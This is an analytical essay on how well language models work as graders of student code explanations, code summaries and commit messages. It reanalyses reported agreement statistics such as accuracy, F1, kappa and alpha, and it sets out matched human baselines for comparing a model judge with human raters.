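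Similarity to an expert's explanation is a weak test of correctness because students don't write like experts. One program that moves a point across a plane contains the line `x += dx;`. The expert wrote that to shift the point's x-coordinate we need to add `dx` to it. One student wrote, "The value of dx is added to variable x." Both are correct. Lekshmi-Narayanan and Brusilovsky (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness of Student Code Explanations*, had already tried METEOR and two other similarity measures on this data, along with the explanations' length, vocabulary and readability. None of these measures separated correct explanations from wrong ones. Most wrong explanations had METEOR scores below 0.3, but so did more than half of the correct ones. Lekshmi Narayanan, Li and Brusilovsky (2026), in *Addressing a Bias in Evaluating of Student Self-Explanations of Worked Programming Examples*,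 argue that similarity scoring is biased against students who explain code correctly in their own words, and that asking a language model directly reduces the bias.

So the 2026 study gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, a description of the program, the code, the line in question and the student's explanation. The model had to answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, without giving a reason. The researchers tried three prompts:

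- The "no definition" prompt didn't say what counts as correct.
- The "behavior" prompt called an explanation correct if it describes what the line does.
- The "construction" prompt called it correct if it says why the program needs the line.

The paper reports an accuracy of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98 for both the behavior prompt and the prompt with no definition. The construction prompt had an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. The best similarity method, which used OpenAI embeddings, had an accuracy of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.72. The paper concludes that language models could effectively replace similarity methods.

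### The same results as counts

The paper also reports the raw counts for each of its five test rounds, which total 1,854 cases. Human annotators had labelled 1,794 of these correct and 60 wrong. The table gives the combined counts and the accuracy, F1 and kappa calculated from them. The last row shows a hypothetical grader that accepts every explanation.

| Grader | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
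|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior prompt | 1,774 | 20 | 46 | 14 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.28 |
| No definition | 1,772 | 22 | 59 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.01 |
| Construction prompt | 1,457 | 337 | 29 | 31 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.09 |
| Accepts everything | 1,794 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0 |

With the behavior prompt, GPT-3.5 passed 46 of the 60 wrong explanations, a false acceptance rate of 77%. The grader that reads nothing had higher accuracy and a higher F1 score.

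Accepting all 1,854 explanations would have produced 60 wrong marks. GPT-3.5 correctly rejected 14 of those 60 wrong explanations but also rejected 20 correct ones, so it made six more errors. Even a perfect grader would have been only 3.2 percentage points more accurate than accepting everything. When wrong explanations are this rare, accuracy mostly measures how rarely a grader rejects correct ones.

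F1 has the same problem in a less visible form. If TP is the number of correct explanations accepted, FP the number of wrong ones accepted and FN the number of correct ones rejected, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{2\times1774}{2\times1774+46+20}=0.982$$

The number of wrong explanations that the grader caught doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. F1 is really meant for finding the members of one class, and here the researchers made "correct" the class to find. If the aim is to find wrong explanations, the 14 that GPT-3.5 caught take the place of the 1,774:

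$$F_1=\frac{2\times14}{2\times14+20+46}=0.30$$

The same grader, on the same data, has an F1 of 0.98 or 0.30 depending on which class one calls positive.

Kappa gives a fairer picture. The annotators called 1,794 cases correct and GPT-3.5 called 1,820 correct, so the agreement expected by chance is already very high:

$$p_e=\frac{1794}{1854}\times\frac{1820}{1854}+\frac{60}{1854}\times\frac{34}{1854}\approx0.9505$$

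$$\kappa=\frac{0.9644-0.9505}{1-0.9505}\approx0.28$$

GPT-3.5 rejected 23% of the wrong explanations and 1.1% of the correct ones, so its grades partly separated the two. But if a teacher had used it as a filter, the share of wrong explanations would have fallen only from 3.2% to 2.5%.

### What the choice of prompt changed

Without a definition of "correct" in the prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 1 of the 60 wrong explanations and rejected 22 correct ones. It was barely more likely to reject a wrong explanation than a correct one, and its kappa of 0.01 is about what rejecting 23 explanations at random would give. Adding a one-sentence definition raised the number of wrong explanations it caught to 14. The paper's headline figures don't show this difference, because accuracy and F1 are rounded to two decimals and are then the same for both prompts.

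The construction prompt caught the most wrong explanations, 31 of 60, but scored worst on accuracy and F1. It also rejected 337 correct explanations, nearly one in five. A teacher could hardly use it to mark students, since more than nine out of ten rejections would be mistaken. It might be acceptable for checking documentation if a person reread everything it rejected, which would mean rereading 368 explanations instead of 1,854, but 29 wrong explanations would still be missed.

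Many of those 337 rejections come from a mismatch of definitions. The construction prompt required an explanation of why the line was there, while the annotators also accepted a plain account of what it does, which is what many students wrote. "The value of dx is added to variable x" is correct by the annotators' rule but arguably incomplete under the prompt's definition. The researchers wrote three definitions to avoid being unfair to either style of explanation, yet one of them still differed from the rubric behind the labels.

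### The comparison with similarity scores

According to the paper, all six methods were tested on a balanced set, with as many wrong explanations as correct ones. To build it, the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS 20B, write wrong explanations until there were 1,794 of each kind. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 generated explanations and found that at least 95% were wrong. The counts for the similarity methods add up to this balanced set of 3,588, but the counts for GPT-3.5 add up to the original 1,854, which had only the 60 wrong explanations from students.

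GPT-3.5's accuracy of 0.96 and the embedding method's 0.65 aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3.5 was tested on the original set and the embedding method on the balanced one. A grader that accepts every explanation would have an accuracy of 0.968 on the original set, slightly above GPT-3.5's, and 0.5 on the balanced set, well below the embedding method's.

Applying GPT-3.5's error rates to a balanced set gives a rough correction. GPT-3.5 accepted 98.9% of the correct explanations and rejected 23.3% of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy would be the average of the two rates, about 0.61, and its F1 would be about 0.72. The embedding method's totals give an accuracy of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.72, so GPT-3.5's large advantage disappears after the correction.

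This doesn't show that the two are equally good. Model-written errors may be cruder and easier to spot than students' errors. If so, GPT-3.5 would have done better on the balanced set than this estimate suggests. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-3.5 on the same 3,588 explanations.

One part of the comparison is valid because both methods graded the same 1,794 correct explanations. GPT-3.5 with the behavior prompt rejected 20 of them, and the embedding method rejected 184. This supports the argument about bias, since fewer students lose credit for wording things in their own way. But a grader that accepted every explanation would be even fairer by this standard, so the standard isn't sufficient on its own.

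### How far to trust the 60 wrong explanations

The labels also have problems. They come from *SelfCode 2.0*, in which Chapagain, Lekshmi Narayanan and colleagues collected the explanations in a 2022 lab study of introductory Java. Working in eight rounds, two doctoral students in computer science marked each explanation as correct or incorrect. Their kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.37, and in six of the eight rounds it was close to zero or only about 0.1. Their raw agreement was 88%, but two people who each marked a random 6% of the explanations as wrong would agree on about 89%.

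Chapagain and colleagues report that this part of the annotation was difficult. Students often write something short and true, such as "Print out the Maximum value", and it is hard to tell whether they understood the line or just read it out. Line-by-line answers often have this problem, and here every answer is about one line.

The 60 wrong cases may represent only 25 or 30 different mistakes, a small number from which to estimate an error rate. Each of the 1,854 cases pairs a student's explanation with an expert's, and one student's explanation can appear in several pairs. GPT-3.5 received only the student's explanation. The four programs have about eight lines each, with 23 to 26 single-sentence explanations per line, so there can't be many more than 800 different explanations. The 2024 study also has 70 wrong cases in what should be a smaller selection of the same pairs, so either some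 labels changed in between or one of the counts is wrong.

GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.28 against the labels is within the range of the two annotators' agreement with each other, so some of its apparent mistakes may be the annotators'. But even if 15 of the 60 explanations labeled wrong were in fact fine, and GPT-3.5 accepted all 15, it would still have passed 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%.

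## Nine programmers and five models rate the same code summaries

Code summaries are harder to grade than student answers, which teachers can often mark right or wrong. Several correct summaries of one function can differ in how much they cover and how easily they read, so researchers usually have people score them on a scale. Crupi and colleagues had nine programmers and five language models score the same 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. The models date from 2023, and most of the other judges in this section date from 2023 or 2024. However, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, by He and colleagues, reports no consistent improvement from three 2026 models on the same summaries.

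### Why they collected new scores

Crupi and colleagues first planned to reuse an existing collection in which 226 developers had given 6,253 ratings to 2,292 Java summaries. But the developers' agreement on content adequacy was low, with an alpha of only about 0.2, so a judge could be right when it disagreed with a label. The summaries were also outdated. Programs from 2020 or earlier had generated them, and some contained a placeholder where the program had failed to produce a word.

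For the new collection, the researchers took the functions with the most statements from CoderEval, a set of programming problems for testing models, because a good summary helps most when the code is long. Removing duplicates left 99 functions in each language, each with its developer's comment. Five models then each wrote one summary per function: three sizes of Meta's open model CodeLlama, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Counting the developers' comments, that should have made 1,188 summaries, but some models returned nothing for a few Python functions.

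All nine raters had a master's degree in computing, and four had a doctorate in software engineering. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on content adequacy, on conciseness, and on fluency and understandability. For the last criterion, the older study had asked only about fluency. Crupi and colleagues added understandability because current models rarely write clumsy English, but a fluent summary can still confuse someone who doesn't know the system. They also wrote guidelines defining each score.

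Alpha among the raters was 0.81 for content adequacy in Java and 0.69 in Python. It was lower for conciseness (0.58 in Java and 0.57 in Python) and for fluency and understandability (0.62 and 0.56). Crupi and colleagues attribute this agreement to the guidelines, which probably helped, but the raters and the summaries had changed too. Nine people with a background in code summarisation had replaced 226 developers, and the new summaries ranged from poor to excellent, which raises alpha by itself. To separate these effects, a second group would have had to score the new summaries without guidelines.

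The conciseness ratings show how much the range of scores affects alpha. The raters found nearly everything concise, and the average for each source of Java summaries was between 4.45 and 4.92. All three raters gave the same conciseness score to 64% of the Java summaries and the same content adequacy score to only 51%, yet alpha was much lower for conciseness.

### Four ways to ask the judge

Each model judged the summaries under four prompts. The plain prompt gave only one-line definitions of the criteria, and the second added the raters' guidelines. The step-by-step version asked the model to reason about the summary, then included that reasoning in a new prompt that asked for the scores. The last version combined the reasoning with the guidelines.

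Crupi and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the median of the three human scores. Averaged over the three criteria and two languages, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.45 with the plain prompt, 0.32 with the guidelines, 0.36 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.40 with both. They chose the plain prompt as the best compromise. Its reported figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the same summaries used to choose it.

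Adding the guidelines to the plain prompt lowered GPT-4-turbo's agreement in all six comparisons. The largest drop was for conciseness in Python, from 0.36 to 0.03. This is odd if the guidelines helped the people agree. Perhaps some of the distinctions are easier for a person to apply. For example, a summary gets a 4 instead of a 5 for understandability if it needs specialist knowledge of the subject, and a model trained on text about almost every subject may have trouble recognizing which knowledge is specialist. But the guidelines raised GPT-3.5-turbo's alpha for conciseness, from −0.23 to 0.13 in Java and from −0.37 to 0.29 in Python.

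The wording of the short definitions could also have caused trouble. The plain prompt defines conciseness as "the extent to which the comment contains unnecessary information" and then asks for a score from very poor to very good. By that definition, a padded comment is highly concise. Most readers will guess that the researchers meant the opposite, but a weaker model might apply the definition literally.

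### Only one usable judge

With the plain prompt, the alphas against the human median were as follows. CodeLlama 34B was the largest CodeLlama model in the study.

| Criterion | Language | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | Java | 0.58 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Content adequacy | Python | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Conciseness | Java | 0.40 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
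| Conciseness | Python | 0.36 | −0.37 | −0.10 |
| Fluency and understandability | Java | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Fluency and understandability | Python | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Crupi and colleagues call GPT-4-turbo "a reliable judge of code summary quality". This is reasonable for content adequacy but overstates its reliability on the other two criteria. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model, agreed more closely with the human raters on the fluency of Java summaries.

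The CodeLlama models hardly distinguished good summaries from bad ones. The smallest, CodeLlama 7B, gave almost every Java summary a 4 for content adequacy. For conciseness, its alpha was −0.64, and it gave a 3 to 354 of the 594 Java summaries where the raters' median was 5. Alpha can turn negative when one grader is consistently stricter than the other, as it did for the two raters of the question about printing integers, so the negative value doesn't mean that CodeLlama 7B ranked the summaries backwards.

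Crupi and colleagues left out three DeepSeek Coder models, the largest about the size of CodeLlama 34B, because they failed to return scores for more than half of the summaries. The researchers suspect that three criteria at once were too many, since the same models could usually give a single verdict on whether code was correct. GPT-4-turbo did worse at judging correctness than at rating summaries, with a kappa against the test results of only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

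### Do judges prefer their own summaries?

Because five models both wrote and judged summaries, the study could test for self-preference. A judge that simply gives high scores to the best writer isn't biased, even if that writer is itself. So the researchers subtracted the human median from the judge's score and looked at whether the difference was larger for the judge's own summaries. These are the average scores for content adequacy in Java:

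| Who wrote the summaries | Raters | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.51 | 4.84 | 4.00 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 3.81 | 4.72 | 4.01 |
| The original developers | 2.97 | 3.26 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 3.51 | 4.46 | 4.02 |

CodeLlama 7B scored its own summaries 1.14 points above the raters, but this is weak evidence of self-preference because it gave about 4 to everyone's summaries and its own were the worst. GPT-4-turbo scored its own summaries 0.13 points above the raters and CodeLlama 7B's 0.63 points above. Crupi and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-4-turbo on any of the three criteria, and they reached the same conclusion from the Python results.

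I would put less weight on that result than they do, if only because of the scale.

The raters gave GPT-4-turbo's summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so no judge could have overrated them by more than 0.32 points on average. A fairer test would need GPT-4-turbo summaries that people thought mediocre, and there were few of those.

The table also shows that a judge can rank the sources well even when it agrees poorly with the raters on single summaries. GPT-4-turbo put the six sources in the same order as the raters, except that it swapped the last two. GPT-3.5-turbo matched the raters' order exactly, although its alpha on these summaries was only 0.18. Its scores were 0.3 to 1.6 points too high, which greatly reduced agreement on single summaries but didn't change the order of the averages.

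### A much higher figure

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.82 between an LLM judge's scores and people's scores. Its method, CodeRPE, prompts GPT-4 to play a role, such as a code reviewer or the code's original author. It also gives GPT-4 four summaries that people have already scored. GPT-4 then scores a new summary from 0 to 4 on one of four qualities: coherence, consistency with the code, fluency or relevance.

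Fifteen annotators scored the same 300 Java summaries, and the researchers averaged their scores. When GPT-4 acted as a code reviewer without seeing a reference comment, its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the human averages. The other three roles reached 0.80 to 0.81, so the choice of role made little difference.

The figure is high largely because bad summaries were easy to spot. Five neural networks that predated chatbots wrote the summaries, and such networks often produced nonsense. For a function that marks a session token as removed, one of them wrote "unmarks one create particular token data data data set for request". Word-overlap metrics also did better on these summaries. The best version of BLEU reached 0.64 and ROUGE-L reached 0.54, compared with the 0.28 and 0.21 that Robinson and Kummerfeld measured on theirs.

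Wu and colleagues also give Kendall's tau, which was 0.56 for the same scores. Tau is the share of summary pairs that the two graders put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data, so a tau from one study can be lower than a Spearman correlation from another even when the graders in both studies agree equally well.

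As in Crupi and colleagues' study, a simple request worked about as well as an elaborate one. With an older OpenAI model, Wu and colleagues got a Spearman correlation of 0.72 by asking only for a number. Adding a list of evaluation steps gave 0.71, and asking for an explanation after the score gave 0.68. Averaging the judge's scores over three runs raised the correlation to 0.78.

One of the judge's mistakes involved the function `poln`, which converts an object to text, passes it to `po` and then calls `pln`. The summary said that the function prints the text followed by a new line, and the judge gave it full marks for consistency. But the judge couldn't verify this, because the code it saw didn't include the definitions of `po` and `pln`. The summary may well be right, since the names suggest printing.

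### A much lower figure

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, tested several kinds of judge on three tasks. On translating code between programming languages, the best method had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with human scores. On code summaries, the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.47, while no LLM judge's correlation reached 0.3. GPT-4o's was 0.23, and several smaller judges had negative correlations.

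The test used 150 summaries written by code models from 2023 and 2024. Two people scored each summary from 1 to 5 for readability and for consistency with the code, then gave an overall score. Their overall scores correlated at 0.74. If their errors were independent, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.92 with the average of two such raters, so noise in the human scores explains very little of the drop to 0.23.

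Wang and colleagues blame long summaries. They wanted something like a one-sentence comment, but many models described the code step by step. In their example, a method goes through a directory and filters out some entries. The model's summary takes several paragraphs and includes the error handling and debug messages. The raters gave it 2.75 and GPT-4o gave it 5, with a rationale that praised the summary for leaving nothing out.

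This explanation is plausible, but the raters saw the developer's reference comment next to each summary, and the LLM judges didn't. A short reference may have made the long summaries look worse to the raters. It may also have helped ROUGE-L, which scores similarity to that same comment.

Asking GPT-4o to compare summaries didn't help. When it had to choose the better of two summaries or call a tie, it matched the human verdict in 25% of cases, worse than guessing at random among the three answers. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it kept its verdict only 16% of the time.

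### Why the figures are so far apart

A judge's score depends heavily on which summaries it grades. CodeRPE had to tell broken sentences from sound ones, whereas Wang and colleagues' judges had to choose among fluent texts that differed in length and focus. Teams today face a task closer to the second, because current models rarely write nonsense.

The criteria also differ. Crupi and colleagues' raters scored content adequacy separately, so a long summary could get a 5 for covering everything and lose marks only for conciseness. Wang and colleagues' raters gave one overall score, which could drop because a summary was long. If GPT-4-class models give high scores for completeness and don't mark down padding, they should agree with people best on content adequacy, less well on conciseness, and poorly on an overall score that is lower for long summaries. The three results fit that pattern, although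 no one has tested it by applying both rubrics to the same summaries.

The studies also use different statistics. Crupi and colleagues' alpha falls when a judge scores consistently too high, but this does not affect the correlations in the other two studies. GPT-4-turbo's 0.58 and CodeRPE's 0.82 therefore can't be compared directly. CodeRPE also had a steadier target, because the average of fifteen people's scores contains less noise than the median of three.

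Reviews of the field tend to hide these differences. In their 2026 review of prompt-driven summarisation, Farjana and colleagues list several studies as showing "strong" agreement between people and a judge without giving a number. Those with numbers measured different things:

| What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 4 with two of the study's authors, on summaries at the level of whole repositories | Correlations of 0.59 to 0.84 |
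| GPT-4o with two experts, on whether summaries of 25 C and C++ functions were trivial | 94.6% raw agreement |
| GPT-4o with the same experts, on whether the summaries were sufficient | 72% raw agreement |
| An LLM judge with automatic measures of semantic similarity | About 0.70 to 0.85 |

The last row contains no human scores, so it can't show that the judge agrees with people. The 94.6% is raw agreement, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the summaries were trivial.

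*From Code to Courtroom*, the 2025 survey by He and colleagues, is more optimistic about LLM judges than the evidence allows. It cites Crupi and colleagues and CodeRPE among the studies confirming that these judges match people's views of code summaries better than traditional measures do. But Crupi and colleagues compared the judges only with people and didn't test BLEU or ROUGE on their summaries. The survey also describes Wang and colleagues' good result on code translation, but its discussion of code summaries doesn't mention that ROUGE-L outperformed their judges on that task.

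None of the three main studies reports how often a judge passes a summary that people would reject. Crupi and colleagues considered analysing the judges' mistakes but decided that a five-point scale with three criteria gave no clear way to tell a right verdict from a wrong one. A team that wants to use such a judge could set its own passing score, such as a 4 for content adequacy, and then count how often the judge passes summaries that people scored 1 or 2.

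## Whether a model agrees with people as well as another person does

GPT-4-turbo's scores for the content adequacy of Java summaries had an alpha of 0.58 with the median of three raters. How good that is depends on how closely another person would have agreed with the raters on the same summaries. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He and colleagues measured this for the 1,163 summaries that Crupi and colleagues collected and for two other datasets. They also tested three models from 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and two judges that combine several agents. On each full dataset, the best judge from the original study agreed with the raters less closely than another rater did, although on one dataset the difference could be due to chance. The newer judges were no better overall.

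### Why the usual comparison flatters a judge

Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label to the raters' agreement with one another. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe a change to the code. Six developers scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described what changed and how well it explained why. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation with the developers' average of 0.65 on "what" and 0.78 on "why". The scores of pairs of developers correlated at about the same level (0.67 on average for "what"), and the researchers concluded that GPT-4 had reached human-level proficiency.

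But it is easier to correlate with the average of six people's scores than with one person's. Suppose each rater's score is the message's real quality plus a personal error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Two raters then correlate at 0.5. Averaging six raters partly cancels their errors, so a seventh person of the same skill correlates with the average at 0.65. A model as error-prone as a person would also get 0.65, and would seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. A model could have more than twice a person's error variance and still correlate with the average at 0.5.

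By the same reasoning, if two developers correlate at 0.67 with each other, each should correlate at about 0.78 with the average of the other five. GPT-4's correlation of 0.65 on "what" is well below that.

### The matched human baseline

He and colleagues correct for this by measuring people against the same easier target. They hold out one rater and compare that rater's score for each item with the median of the remaining raters' scores. They repeat this for every rater, pool all the pairs of scores and compute a single alpha, which is the matched human baseline.

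Suppose three raters give a summary 5, 4 and 3, and the judge gives it 5. The judge's 5 is compared with the median of all three, 4. The held-out 5 is compared with 3.5 (the median of 4 and 3), the held-out 4 with 4, and the held-out 3 with 4.5. For the 594 Java summaries this makes 1,782 human pairs. The two ways of measuring the judge's shortfall are then

$$\text{raw gap}=\alpha_{\text{raters}}-\alpha_{\text{judge}}$$

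$$\text{matched gap}=\alpha_{\text{held-out}}-\alpha_{\text{judge}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{raters}}$ is the raters' agreement with one another, $\alpha_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's agreement with the median of all raters, and $\alpha_{\text{held-out}}$ is the matched baseline. A positive gap means that people are ahead. These are three of the nine overall comparisons:

| What the raters scored | Raters with one another | Original study's best judge | Matched human baseline |
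|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy of Java summaries (3 raters) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| How well commit messages say why (6 raters) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of Java code (9 raters) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge is ahead of the raters in the usual comparison but behind them in the matched one. For code summaries, the judge was already well behind before the correction, which is small because the median of two scores is only their midpoint and cancels little error.

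As a cross-check, He et al. dropped the median and treated the judge as one more rater. On Java content adequacy, the average alpha was 0.81 between two human raters and 0.56 between GPT-4-turbo and one human rater. In all nine comparisons, the gap calculated this way was within 0.07 of the matched one.

Other researchers have built formal tests of whether a model can replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also holds out each person in turn, and a model passes if it does better than at least half of them, with some allowance for being cheaper. That test needs the same people to rate every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*, so their test would suit the code summaries, whose published ratings don't identify the raters. It replaces one of three human ratings on each item with the model's. The model passes if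 the panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by no more than a tenth, with allowance for sampling error. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about code. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step prompts, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. On one dataset every model they tried passed, and on four others none did, so whether a model passes depends heavily on the task.

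### The code summaries

The table gives each judge's alpha with the raters' median over all summaries.

| Criterion | Language | Matched baseline | GPT-4-turbo | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Content adequacy | Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
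| Conciseness | Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Conciseness | Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Fluency | Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fluency | Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

GPT-4-turbo's figures for conciseness and fluency differ by up to 0.07 from those Crupi and colleagues published, perhaps because the two teams used different forms of alpha. The last two columns show the multi-agent judges. In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate a common score. SE-Jury applies several judging strategies and combines their verdicts. He and colleagues ran both on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, because they need many calls for each item.

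GPT-4-turbo is significantly below the baseline in all six rows. The newer judges are also significantly below it in 28 of their 30 comparisons, with CodeVisionary's scores for conciseness as the two exceptions. The three newer single models beat GPT-4-turbo in only 5 of 18 comparisons, by 0.12 at most.

Most judges have much lower alphas for conciseness than for content adequacy, but people also agree less about conciseness. On Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo is 0.11 below the human baseline for conciseness and 0.26 below it for content adequacy. The three newer single models do far worse on Java conciseness, at 0.32 to 0.57 below the baseline, probably in part because the raters gave most Java summaries a 5 for conciseness, so a judge that is only a little stricter can lose most of its alpha. These models did better on Python, where the raters were unanimous about conciseness less often.

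#### By degree of consensus

An overall alpha mixes summaries that the raters agreed on with summaries they disputed. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review, had already recommended reporting the two separately. He and colleagues sorted the summaries into three groups, or consensus strata, according to whether all three raters gave the same score, two did, or none did. For GPT-4-turbo and content adequacy the results were:

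| The three raters' scores | Share of Java | GPT-4-turbo | Matched baseline | Share of Python | GPT-4-turbo | Matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 51% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 32% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Two the same | 45% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 56% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| All different | 4% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 12% | 0.41 | −0.02 |

The 1.00 in the first row is true by definition, since the group contains only summaries that the raters scored identically. GPT-4-turbo reached only 0.63 in Java and 0.68 in Python on these summaries, which should be the easiest to score. On the same groups, the five newer judges ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for content adequacy, 0.20 to 0.40 for fluency, and −0.28 to 0.55 for conciseness.

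### Commit messages and readable code

He and colleagues used the 400 commit messages that developers had written. GPT-4 was far below the baseline on "what" (0.41 against 0.65) but close to it on "why" (0.75 against 0.78). When they treated GPT-4 as an additional rater on "why", it was 0.04 behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.07. A model can therefore agree with people almost as well as another person does on one question about a text, and much less well on another about the same text.

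The newer models reversed this pattern somewhat. Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.45 to 0.54 on "what", better than GPT-4, and 0.60 to 0.64 on "why", clearly worse than GPT-4. SE-Jury scored 0.15 on "what" and −0.04 on "why".

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the readability data. Nine students rated how easy 124 pieces of Java code were to read, rather than grading explanations of the code. Mistral Large, the best of the original study's larger models, scored 0.28 against a baseline of 0.40, but with so few items the difference could be due to chance. The three newer single models scored only 0.17 to 0.19. The multi-agent judges beat the baseline, with 0.52 for CodeVisionary and 0.46 for SE-Jury. Neither lead was statistically significant in the main analysis, but CodeVisionary's was significant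 in a check that compared both it and each held-out student with the same eight raters.

This is the best result for any judge in the study, and it comes from the dataset where people agreed least, with an alpha of only 0.23 among the students.

### Why judges seem to beat people on disputed items

On the Java summaries that all three raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the held-out raters. The lead was the same size in Python, and both were statistically significant. This may not mean that the model is better than people at the hard cases.

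This result is almost inevitable because the group includes only summaries that these same raters disagreed about. Their agreement on those summaries has to be poor, but the judge's doesn't. Suppose three raters gave a summary 2, 3 and 5. The 2 is 2 points from the median of the other two scores, the 3 is half a point away and the 5 is 2.5 points away, an average of 1.67. The median of all three is 3, so a judge that gives a 2, 3 or 4 without reading the summary is at most 1 point away.

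*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern outside programming. In one dataset, five people labelled each pair of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other. Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the pairs with the least agreement, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the model and the majority label. On unanimous pairs, the model's alpha was only 0.83. In a simulation with enough disputed items, even a program that assigned labels at random could appear to agree with people better than they agreed with each other. When two people disagree, a random third label matches either one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

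He and colleagues tested this explanation with a person in the judge's place. They held out one of the three raters, called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if they were the model. On content adequacy, the held-out rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so this comparison makes an ordinary rater appear further above human level than the model.

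For commit messages, most of GPT-4's apparent lead over the developers came from comparing them against unequal targets. On the half of the messages where the developers' scores for "why" differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the developers was 0.63, and their agreement with one another was 0.40. The matched baseline was 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance.

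With six raters, He and colleagues could also use three developers' scores to choose the disputed messages and the other three's scores as the baseline for agreement. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways of splitting the six. When compared with individual developers, GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07. These results are consistent with GPT-4 being about as good as one more developer on these messages, but not with it being much better.

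### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Tables by consensus group are awkward for ranking many judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It is 0 for a scorer that picks scores at random and 1 for a typical human rater. For each item it uses three average distances, in points on the scale:

- *C* is the distance between one rater and another.
- *D* is the distance between the judge and a rater.
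- *R* is the distance between a random scorer and a rater. The random scorer ignores the item and picks each score as often as the raters used it overall.

Each item has a weight *w*, equal to *R* − *C*, or 0 if that is negative. Items on which people agree much better than chance count the most. Summing over all items,

$$\text{HCA}=\frac{\sum w\,(R-D)}{\sum w\,(R-C)}$$

He and colleagues illustrate this with three items and three raters, on a scale where the raters used all five scores equally often overall.

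All three raters gave the first item a 5, so *C* is 0. The random scorer is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points away, so *R* is 2 and the weight is 2. The second item got 4, 4 and 3. The three pairs of raters differ by 0, 1 and 1, so *C* is 2/3. *R* is 4/3, and the weight is 2/3. The third item got 1, 3 and 5, so *C* is about 2.67. *R* is only about 1.73, so the raters were further from each other than a random scorer would be from them. The weight is therefore 0, and the item drops out.

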